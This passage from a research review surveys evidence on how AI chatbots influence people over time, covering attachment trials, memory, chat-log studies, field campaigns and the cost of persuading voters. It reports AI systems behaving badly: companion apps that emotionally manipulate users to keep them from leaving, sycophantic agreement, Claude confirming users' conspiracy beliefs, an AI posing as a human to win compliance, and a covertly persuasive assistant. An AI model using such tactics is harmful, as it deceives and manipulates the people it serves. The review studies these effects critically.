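Regression to the mean could even look like persuasion that grows over time, because someone asked again within minutes may remember the first answer and repeat it, but after two weeks will probably answer afresh. The neutral cases are a poor check because their average rating began at 5.4, near the middle of the scale, where regression would have little effect in either direction. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. Choosing the direction of the argument at random would have avoided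 the problem.

### Attachment, trust and reliance

Repeated conversations might also increase influence indirectly. A person who likes a chatbot, confides in it and is used to taking its advice may be easier for it to persuade later. Several randomized trials have tracked these feelings and habits over days or weeks. Their results suggest possible routes to influence, but they don't show whether anyone moved toward a position the chatbot was promoting.

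The most detailed trial is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to set how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship with the user, from cold and formal to warm, personal and apparently emotional. They randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of this setting, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions.

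On scales from 0 to 100, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot felt 10.3 points more understood than people with a relationship-avoiding one, and 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, using its information or acting on its advice. People were most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put some people off.

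Some of these effects shrank over time, while others grew. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. The effect of conversation topic on reliance grew. People assigned to emotional conversations relied on the chatbot 7.2 points more than those assigned to political ones after the first week, and 10.1 points more after the fourth. A chatbot can therefore become less interesting to its users while they come to depend on it more.

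Both comparisons are between randomly assigned groups, which makes them better evidence than a trend within one group. For example, sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, but mainly because of the final week, when people were about to lose access. The rise may reflect the end of the study more than a gradually deepening bond.

Kirk and colleagues also found that after a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people were more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious, by 4.9 points. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered the same questions about a month later. The difference there was 0.9 points, which could have been chance. The researchers conclude that the belief takes repeated conversations to form. But the people with daily conversations answered at the end of their last session, while those with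 one session answered about a month after it, so any effect of a single conversation might have faded. To settle this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to one session or twenty and schedule the last session for the same day in both groups.

Affirmation also seems to make people more willing to take a chatbot's advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions. People with the affirming version reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. Their preference for consulting friends and family over the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. This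 difference appeared early and then held, so the effect seems to have levelled off rather than accumulated.

People did feel increasingly understood by the affirming chatbot over the three weeks, although it began each session with no record of earlier ones. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.5 compared with 5.7 on a seven-point scale), but did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that friends and relatives can correct a bad judgment that a chatbot has encouraged. That check could weaken if people find conversations with them less rewarding, but the trial did not test whether it did.

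*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers, is harder to interpret. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. After adjusting for time spent chatting, they found that people who used voice were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

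That adjustment weakens the randomized comparison because the assignment itself changed how long people chatted. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Comparing people with equal use, such as six minutes a day, therefore means comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users.

The trial's best-known finding is a correlation between longer daily ChatGPT use and greater loneliness, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and less socializing at the end of the month. But participants chose how long to chat, and lonely or dependent people may chat more. The same caution applies to Fang and colleagues' finding that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show the effect of a month of use compared with none. Participants also had a reason besides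 attachment to keep returning, since they received $100 for completing the study, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier five-week study in which 89 people were encouraged to chat socially with a general-purpose assistant for ten minutes a day. They grew more attached to the assistant but not more dependent on it.

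Studies that last longer lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, and about a quarter of those no longer used chatbots. People who keep using a chatbot for a year are a self-selected group, and an observational study like this one can't separate the chatbot's effects on them from their reasons for staying.

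### A week of messages from a stranger

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone online before asking for money. In a small experiment, participants texted two partners for seven days, believing both were human, though one was an AI. The researchers measured both trust and whether participants did what their partner asked. The conversations stayed platonic, and the researchers told everyone the truth afterwards.

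Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They reported more trust in the AI than in the human partner, especially emotional trust. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. 46 percent complied with the AI's request, compared with 18 percent with the human's.

Those percentages correspond to ten and four people in a group of 22. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some of the difference may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real criminals would probably do better.

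The experiment shows that an AI posing as a person can keep up a week-long acquaintance and then get some people to act on a request. People might have complied just as often with a friendly stranger they had met an hour earlier. The experiment couldn't rule this out, because no group received the same request on the first day and the researchers measured trust only at the end.

### What memory and personalization add

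A chatbot that remembers earlier sessions could avoid repeating arguments that failed and return to concerns the person had mentioned. *MERIT* (2026) proposes such a system for persuasive conversations that recur over several years. It keeps separate records of what was said, how receptive the person seemed, which approaches worked and what each side conceded. The design is plausible, but that does not show that it would persuade real people more over time.

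In the trials with real users, chatbot memory has had small effects or none. Kirk and colleagues gave about half of their daily users a chatbot that received summaries of earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without summaries. Yet they did not find it more engaging, likeable or helpful. They did see it as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3 points, and it seemed more conscious to them, by 4.5 points.

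Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found much the same over a shorter period. For five days in a row, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot that remembered their earlier sessions, one that had a profile of them based on a long questionnaire, or one that knew nothing about them. In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot, saw it as more competent and were readier to take its advice from day to day. Memory did not make closeness rise faster. Every group had the same number of sessions, so the daily rise could reflect growing familiarity with the chatbot or with the survey.

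After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalization. The memory group can't have been reacting to being remembered, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalize may have changed how the chatbot talked.

The chatbot's memory may have had two effects relevant to persuasion. The rate at which people shared personal information grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them. In a task at the end of the study, they also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, but no more of its impossible ones. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they need repeating.

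None of this establishes how memory affects persuasion on a particular issue. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes findings on personalized persuasion as conflicting, and suggests the conflict may come from differences in how researchers personalize. Most experiments give the model a person's age, politics or starting opinion, but a record of which arguments that person rejected last week could be more useful.

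No published trial appears to have randomly assigned persuaders to have a memory or not and then tracked opinions on the same issue over several weeks. Kirk and colleagues have data that come close. Their participants talked with a chatbot every week about a moral dilemma and about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, and half of them had a chatbot that remembered them. The researchers planned their analyses of these data in advance but left the results for a separate paper.

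## What records of ordinary chatbot use show

In most of the studies so far, someone told the AI to defend a position or sell something. People usually use chatbots for other tasks, such as rewriting an email or checking a symptom, where nobody has told the chatbot to change their minds. It may still influence them through the facts it selects, the side it leans toward or how readily it agrees with them. Records of real conversations show how often chatbots have an opportunity to influence users, but rarely what those users believed before and afterwards.

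### How often politics comes up

Velez and colleagues conclude that persuasive conversations "rarely occur naturally". In much larger collections of chats, politics is also a small part of what people ask about. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify the user messages in 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found politics in 3.9 percent of the conversations. Zu defined politics broadly, counting requests for help with a complaint to a public agency as well as arguments about a candidate.

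| Collection | Conversations | Share with political content |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, from ChatGPT services whose users agreed to data collection | 3,176,122 | 3.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat, from a site for comparing models | 991,075 | 3.9% |
| ShareChat, from links that users made public | 129,337 | 18.7% |

None of these collections is a random sample of chatbot users. The shared conversations are probably more political because people share what they find interesting or want others to see. The true figures may be a little lower, since human coders agreed with only 77 percent of the "political" labels in a test set.

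Elections and voting were the topic of 4.8 percent of WildChat's political conversations, or about one in 630 of all its conversations. Across the three collections, users asked for information or an explanation in 64.7 percent of political messages and expressed or argued an opinion in 9.4 percent. Chatbots therefore have many more chances to influence someone who is trying to understand an issue than to win a political argument.

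A small share of conversations can involve a large share of users. If someone has 30 conversations a month and each has a 1.3 percent chance of being political, they have about a one in three chance of having at least one political conversation that month.

### Voters who ask for advice

A survey of British voters found a similar share. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, questioned 2,499 eligible voters just after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32 percent had researched current affairs or political issues with one before the election, which is 13 percent of all eligible voters. A differently worded question gave a lower figure. When asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, 9 percent of all respondents named chatbots and 54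 percent named television.

Among those who had used chatbots for politics, 47 percent thought this had influenced their perspective. Such self-reports measure influence poorly, because people may credit a chatbot for a view they would have reached anyway, or not notice that it changed their minds.

For the 2026 US midterms, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. Other voters used chatbots to check viral claims or research minor races with little news coverage. Chatbot answers could matter most in those races, since voters may know almost nothing else about the candidates.

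NPR also cites Pew Research Center survey figures showing that about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them. That is roughly one adult in five, but the figure covers searches for information of any kind, so it doesn't show how many people sought voting advice.

Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select points that reinforce the way a voter already leans. The voter would become more confident without learning much. A study that recorded only vote choice would miss this effect, and it could also miss the harm from practical errors. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published the day before the election, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. Someone given bad information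 about how to vote could lose their vote without changing their opinion.

### What an audit of persuasive techniques can detect

Poungpeth and colleagues audited chatbot replies and found a persuasive technique in nearly every one. They define "spontaneous persuasion" as a model's use of persuasive techniques in everyday situations that don't call for persuasion. In one invented example, a student with depression asks for advice, and the model mentions that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. The researchers count this as social proof, an appeal to what many other people do or experience.

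They took 40 popular Reddit posts from forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into an opening question. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing, while one of five models answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each answer against a list of 40 techniques.

Two people first labelled 53 answers themselves to test this labelling. They agreed closely overall, but only moderately when every technique counted equally, which suggests the rarer techniques were hard to recognize.

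Logical appeals appeared in 69 percent of the models' replies. Framing, which means presenting a matter in a particular light, appeared in 34 percent. In conversations about mental health, 53 percent of replies contained encouragement, compared with 20 percent overall. Of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63 percent contained at least one persuasion technique.

The researchers also ran conversations in which they told the models to be as persuasive as possible. Logical appeals rose only slightly, to 77 percent, but framing rose by 18 percentage points, and invitations to reflect fell from about 21 to 4 percent of replies. An audit that tracked those last two techniques might detect that a model had started to push its users. It would not show whether the users were persuaded, since a user may already agree with an argument or ignore it.

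### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Experiments with people suggest that chatbots can shift opinions even when nobody tells them to. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of them then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers either gave the model no position or told it to maintain one side, but never told it to persuade. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI.

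People moved toward whichever position the researchers had assigned to the model, and moved further when that position was pro-feminist. GPT-4o also moved people in a pro-feminist direction when it had no assigned position. Frantzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a built-in leaning.

They also found that nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users or avoided really challenging them. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, but this is weak evidence that it had no effect, because there were so few conversations without it to compare.

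The control group shows that people didn't move merely because they had thought about feminism, but they might have moved as far after reading about it elsewhere. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 1,147 people used either a chatbot or a search engine to research political topics such as immigration and climate change. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, and both moved toward progressive views. The size of each change was similar in the two groups. A shift after a chatbot conversation may therefore come more from the information available on a subject than from anything particular to the chatbot.

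The trial was too imprecise to show that chatbots and search improve knowledge equally. Within its margin of error, the chatbots could have improved knowledge by anywhere from about a third less than search to about half more. In further trials with 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to persuade or flatter users made no detectable difference to their belief in true and false statements. But the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

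A change of opinion is not necessarily harmful either. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, found that language models substantially influenced 4,088 Americans who discussed policy proposals with them. They see the central challenge as distinguishing beneficial from harmful influence in a way people can accept as legitimate. In all these experiments, as in those on deliberate persuasion, the researchers chose the topic.

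### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and their makers usually earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They first used records of real conversations to measure how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Users did so in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot.

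The researchers then audited six real apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, they sent a standard farewell after four exchanges, and two researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai, 13.5 percent for Chai and zero for Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average without Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31 percent.

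The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although no real user took part. If users of the other five apps say goodbye about as often as Flourish or Cleverbot users did, they would get a manipulative reply in roughly 4 to 9 percent of conversations.

A separate experiment tested whether such replies keep people talking. In it, 1,161 American adults each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the researchers had built, said goodbye, and received one of six fixed replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

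| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Refusal to let the person go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise at such an early exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea not to leave because it needs the person | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

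All five manipulative replies kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye, but seldom because people were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had written back after a manipulative reply. In 75 percent of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent the person was being polite. The most effective reply hinted that there was one more thing to say. People naturally ask what it is, so part of the extra time is just the time it takes to finish that exchange.

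This is persuasion in that it changed what people did, but the change lasted only a minute or two in a single paid session. The tactics may not benefit the companies. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that they made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. Only the apps' own records could show whether users actually leave.

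### Conversations that may distort a user's judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for a more serious kind of influence, which it calls "disempowerment". The researchers define this as false beliefs about reality, value judgments that aren't truly the person's own, or actions that conflict with the person's values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause any of these.

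One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. To protect privacy, the system then grouped similar conversations and summarized them for the researchers.

The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs about reality, which applied to 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about health, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

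In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote long series of romantic messages that the user seemed to send unchanged. Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing with what the user already thought than by inventing something new.

The researchers also looked for signs of resulting harm, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some people had sent a message that Claude drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never come back to tell it.

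Classification errors could also make the rates too high. More than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a rating one level off could still mistake a moderate case for a severe one. Severe ratings are so rare that if the model wrongly gave them to one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 percent rated severe.

The transcripts also don't show how much Claude contributed. Someone who thinks they are being followed might have become more certain of it without a chatbot. To estimate Claude's effect, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people whose chatbot questioned the belief instead of confirming it.

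In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. But in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, users were slightly less willing to keep using an assistant that covertly argued against their views. Companies that want satisfied customers may therefore have a reason to avoid making chatbots that push unwelcome opinions, but also a reason to make ones that confirm what people already believe.

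### Grok's public answers and the South Africa episode

Most chatbot conversations are private, but users of the social network X can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, and get an answer that everyone in the thread can read. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of these requests and answers from 7 March to 28 May 2025. Politics came up in 38 percent of them, far more than in the collections of ordinary chats. People most often wanted information (36.6 percent) or asked Grok to verify a claim (17.8 percent), while 12.5 percent wanted to debate.

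The median Grok answer on X got only 44 views, so a typical reply reached few people besides the one who asked. About 77 percent of the users in the data had tagged Grok just once. That probably understates repeated use, because the researchers had only a sample of requests and could have missed others from the same person.

Readers often have nothing else to compare with Grok's answer. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about and found that 84.4 percent had no Community Note, a correction that X's users write and rate. Only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Bobek and colleagues cite research in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time.

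In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into its responses. Researchers could have studied this as a natural experiment, an event they didn't arrange but could analyze much like a trial. According to xAI, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorization early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Users posted examples the same day, and xAI published its explanation on 15 May.

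People on X noticed the claims quickly because they appeared in answers about unrelated subjects. The covert assistant built by Velez and colleagues waited for a suitable opening, and eight weeks of using it made people only slightly more suspicious. The quick discovery on X is therefore weak evidence that people would notice a subtler change.

Since the change came without warning, people who asked Grok a question on 13 May should have been much like those who asked on 14 May. Zu used the same reasoning to study how chatbot use changed when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. American users did not raise politics with chatbots much more often afterwards, but they expressed more opinions, and more emotional and extreme ones. Users in other countries did not change in this way. Chat logs alone are enough for this design because the outcome is what people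 wrote to the chatbot.

To measure what people came to believe about South Africa, researchers would also need records from X of who received or saw an inserted claim, and they would have to survey the 13 May and 14 May users on the same later date. South Africa was already in the news after the first white South Africans admitted as refugees by the Trump administration arrived in the United States on 12 May. Coverage of Grok's behaviour then spread the claim further, often alongside corrections. Surveying both groups on the same date would mean that they had had the same chance to see that news.

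Detecting an average difference of 2 points between the groups would take about 2,500 people in each, under the same assumptions as the sample-size example at the start of this report. Users' later posts about South Africa would be easier to collect than survey answers, but many would have been about Grok's malfunction, and researchers couldn't tell from a joke about the malfunction whether its author believed the claim.

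## Why laboratory and field estimates differ

Estimates of how much a chatbot can influence people have so far varied widely. One open conversation about basic income shifted a hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert remarks on the same policy shifted it by about 1 point. Much of this variation comes from differences in what each study could test. The table compares the main cases on the five properties of strong field evidence.

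| Case | Natural setting | Several turns | Several sessions | Randomized comparison | Outcome that matters outside the study | Main outcome | Direction of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political survey experiments | No | Yes | No | Yes | In a few | Stated views | Toward the AI's side, often strongly |
| Eight-week covert test | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Stated views | Slightly toward the AI's side |
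| Reddit accounts | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Public credit for changing a view | More credit than human comments |
| Influence operations | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Views and replies | Mostly little engagement |
| Campaign texts in Wisconsin | Yes | Some | Unclear | No | No | Replies | About 1% replied, effect unknown |
| Debt collection calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Money repaid | AI collected less than humans |
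| Chatbot for shoppers with a question | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Spending | Up, compared with no service |
| Javo sales agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Revenue per visitor | Up, compared with no agent |
| Sponsored books | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Book chosen | Strongly toward sponsored books |
| Daily chats in Britain | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Attachment and reliance | Slightly up with warmer chatbots |
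| Weekly arguments in Italy | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Self-reported change of opinion | No estimate |
| Week of texting with a disguised AI | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Installing an app | More compliance than with a human |
| Records of ordinary chatbot use | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Subjects people raise | Politics in about 4% of conversations |

The Reddit experiment gets a "no" for randomization because the researchers randomized which version of the AI answered a post, but not whether an AI answered at all. The eight-week test and the British daily chats get a "partly" for setting because participants used the chatbots in their own time but were paid to do so.

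Researchers have most often studied single conversations in paid surveys, with stated views as the outcome. Wardle (2026) finds that research on using language models to counter false beliefs has also mostly measured short-term attitude change in randomized trials. Hölbling and colleagues ended their meta-analysis by calling for longer studies in real-world conditions. Online sales are also well studied.

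Almost no research measures AI political persuasion outside surveys. No published study has randomly assigned voters to a persuasive AI in an ordinary setting and then recorded something they did, such as voting or donating. The one case with all five properties, debt collection, used a scripted phone system that asked people for money they already owed. Nobody has published an estimate of the effect of a current model arguing openly for one position over many sessions.

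### Five factors that multiply

A survey experiment estimates how much a conversation changes the views of someone who has agreed to have it, usually measured within minutes. The average effect of a real campaign on its whole audience also depends on how many people it reaches, how many of them reply, how long they stay, how strong an argument the AI can make in that setting, and how much of the effect lasts until it matters. These factors multiply, so several modest losses can combine into a very large one.

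The next table applies a 10-point survey effect to a hypothetical text-message campaign. The reply rate, the loss from shorter messages and the loss over a month are close to measured values. The other two figures are guesses.

| Step | Share kept | Average effect across the audience (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation in a paid survey | | 10 |
| The first text reaches the person | 80% | 8 |
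| The person replies | 1% | 0.08 |
| Many conversations end early | 50% | 0.04 |
| Short texts carry fewer claims | 70% | 0.028 |
| One month passes | 40% | 0.011 |

The final effect is about 900 times smaller than the survey effect. The reply rate accounts for a factor of 100, and the other four steps together for a factor of 9. The calculation assumes that people who reply are as easy to persuade as survey participants, which nobody has tested.

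The biggest loss comes at a different step in each case. In the eight-week test, users were already talking to the assistant, so it didn't need to get them to reply. Low exposure accounted for only a factor of two in the tenfold gap.

Sales agents lose less of their persuasive effect in the field. Only about 8 percent of visitors wrote to Javo, but shoppers choose when to ask and can buy at once, so the effect doesn't have to last. A voter who talks to a chatbot in September has weeks to forget the conversation before the election. This is one reason we can't infer much about elections from a large gain in sales, even if the agent is equally persuasive in both settings.

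How much of a persuasive effect lasts also depends on how it is measured. In the first of two survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. On an average of three related questions, 57 percent of the effect remained after five weeks (0.206 of an initial 0.363 points on a five-point scale). On the tuition question alone, with answers counted as support or no support, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so about 40 percent remained.

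### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues built their study around the distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. In two experiments with a total of 10,417 participants, chatbots and videos of human advocates were about equally good at getting people to accept a message. The researchers then estimated what each would cost if a campaign also had to pay to get people to receive the message.

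For video, Chen and colleagues started from the 5-percentage-point effect that remained after a month. Survey participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would survive in a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The researchers used the lowest, which leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one extra supporter per 2,000 viewings. At $50 per thousand viewings, a price practitioners gave them for the 2024 election, each persuaded voter costs $100.

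For chatbots, they kept the full 5 points and tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

- Unpaid invitations: $199.74 of advertisements on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations, or $74 per persuaded voter.
- Paid invitations: similar advertisements that offered $1 for a chat produced 102 conversations, or $53 per persuaded voter.
- Survey participants: recruiting people through Prolific cost about $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded voter.

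The estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video therefore depends on cutting the video's survey effect to 1 percent while leaving the chatbot's unchanged. If video advertisements keep just over 2 percent of their survey effect, they are cheaper than all three chatbot methods. At the median expert's estimate of 14 percent, video costs about $7 per persuaded voter. Even at 1 percent, Google's price range of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand viewings would lower the cost to between $5 and $16.

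Some difference in treatment is reasonable, since typing a reply requires attention that a playing video does not. But more than a quarter of the paid Meta conversations ended after one user message, and the researchers assumed that these had the full effect measured in the survey. They also found that people from Prolific engaged more willingly than people from Meta. Hedrih adds that a chatbot may seem more neutral when people meet it in a scientific study. Chen and colleagues call the calculation a bounding exercise and acknowledge that it may overstate chatbots' effects. The $48 to $74 range is probably close to the best case for chatbots using 2025 models.

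Newer models would improve those figures somewhat. In the 2026 experiment on the tuition question, conversations moved people about one and a half times as far as a campaign video did. If recruiting people cost the same, a gain of that size would cut the cost per persuaded voter by a third, to between $32 and $49.

Chen and colleagues focus mainly on scale. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would win about 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid invitation and 73 sent at least two messages in a conversation. This 0.9 percent rate equals the response rate the sponsor reported in Wisconsin, even though the people on Meta were offered a dollar.

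Showing the chatbot invitation to 130 million adults would persuade an estimated 57,000 voters, compared with the 21,000 Chen and colleagues expected from a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people. But again, only the video estimate has been discounted. With the experts' median discount applied to both, the chatbot would persuade about 8,000 people and the advertisements 294,000, which is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that video is easier to scale. They also suspect that a campaign would get fewer replies than they did, because people respond more readily to a university.

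### Why exposure can matter more than persuasiveness

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that digital content varies far more in how many people it reaches than in how persuasive it is, so a larger audience can matter more for mass persuasion than a better argument. The low reply rates illustrate this.

The cases in the table fit this pattern. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI moved people about three times as far as ordinary survey participants did. Potential audiences differed much more. The median answer from Grok on X had 44 views, while the Telegram channels of one Russian operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Followers don't read everything, but each channel's potential audience was still several hundred times larger.

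AI is most persuasive in long, fact-filled conversations, but few people would choose to have one with a campaign. A shorter message is less persuasive but may reach many more people.

This argument applies best to groups that have to compete for an audience, such as campaigns or foreign influence operations. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A company that runs one doesn't need to buy its users' attention, so even a small increase in persuasiveness could affect many people. But the company still has to wait for a relevant conversation, or start one and risk annoying its users, as the eight-week test showed.

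Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, apply similar reasoning to politics as a whole. They expect AI to persuade people less than feared, because most people will still consume little political news and lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. AI makes content easier to produce, but attention remains scarce. On this view, AI will mostly reinforce what people already read and do.

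Yamil Velez is a coauthor of both this paper and the eight-week experiment, so neither independently supports the other. But the paper appeared in May 2026, before the experiment enrolled anyone, and the experiment's result matched the paper's prediction. Velez and colleagues compare the effect of covert persuasion in their study to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view a candidate, which researchers also consider small.

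*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes two exceptions. AI could help groups with few resources produce content and monitor people, and governments that control its development could build their preferred narratives into the models. The second matters here because such a model can slant its answers to questions people were going to ask anyway, so it doesn't have to attract an audience for each message.

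### The same gap without AI

Public information campaigns about elections show a similar gap, even without chatbots. In *Can informational videos increase trust in elections*, Kousser, Gaudette and colleagues (2024) tested videos that explain how officials count ballots accurately. In November 2022 they surveyed 3,038 eligible voters nationwide and more than 5,000 others in Texas, Georgia, Colorado and Los Angeles County, and randomly assigned people to watch a video. The videos often raised trust, including among Republicans, but not always.

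Other survey experiments have found clear effects on false beliefs. In one reported by Scientific American, belief in false statements about elections was 10.6 percent among people who read simple explanations of election security, compared with 19.5 percent in the comparison group.

Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes how Thad Kousser and colleagues then examined a real campaign in the Houston area. A machine-learning model identified roughly 148,000 conservative voters who were likely to distrust elections. From late September 2024 until just before the November election, a random half of them received online videos, text messages, television spots, display advertisements and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections.

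The campaign didn't increase turnout or general confidence in elections, and it didn't reduce belief in illegal voting by non-citizens. It may have raised trust in voting by mail a little. The researchers had turnout records for everyone but measured trust among only about 6,400 people, a month after the campaign began. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size example, a survey of that size could easily miss an average effect below about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale.

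The survey and the Houston campaign differed in more than setting. The campaign chose people who were likely to be sceptical, and it ran during a presidential contest, while the survey followed a midterm. Still, the campaign used several channels for weeks and mostly failed to reproduce the effect that one video had in the survey. The cause of that gap can't be specific to AI.

Field campaigns sometimes work, and they can have effects that an attitude survey would miss. Cao and Athey (2024) ran an experiment with 14,000 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2022 midterms. Their treatment raised trust by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured voters may have felt less need to vote.

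### How surveys could understate influence

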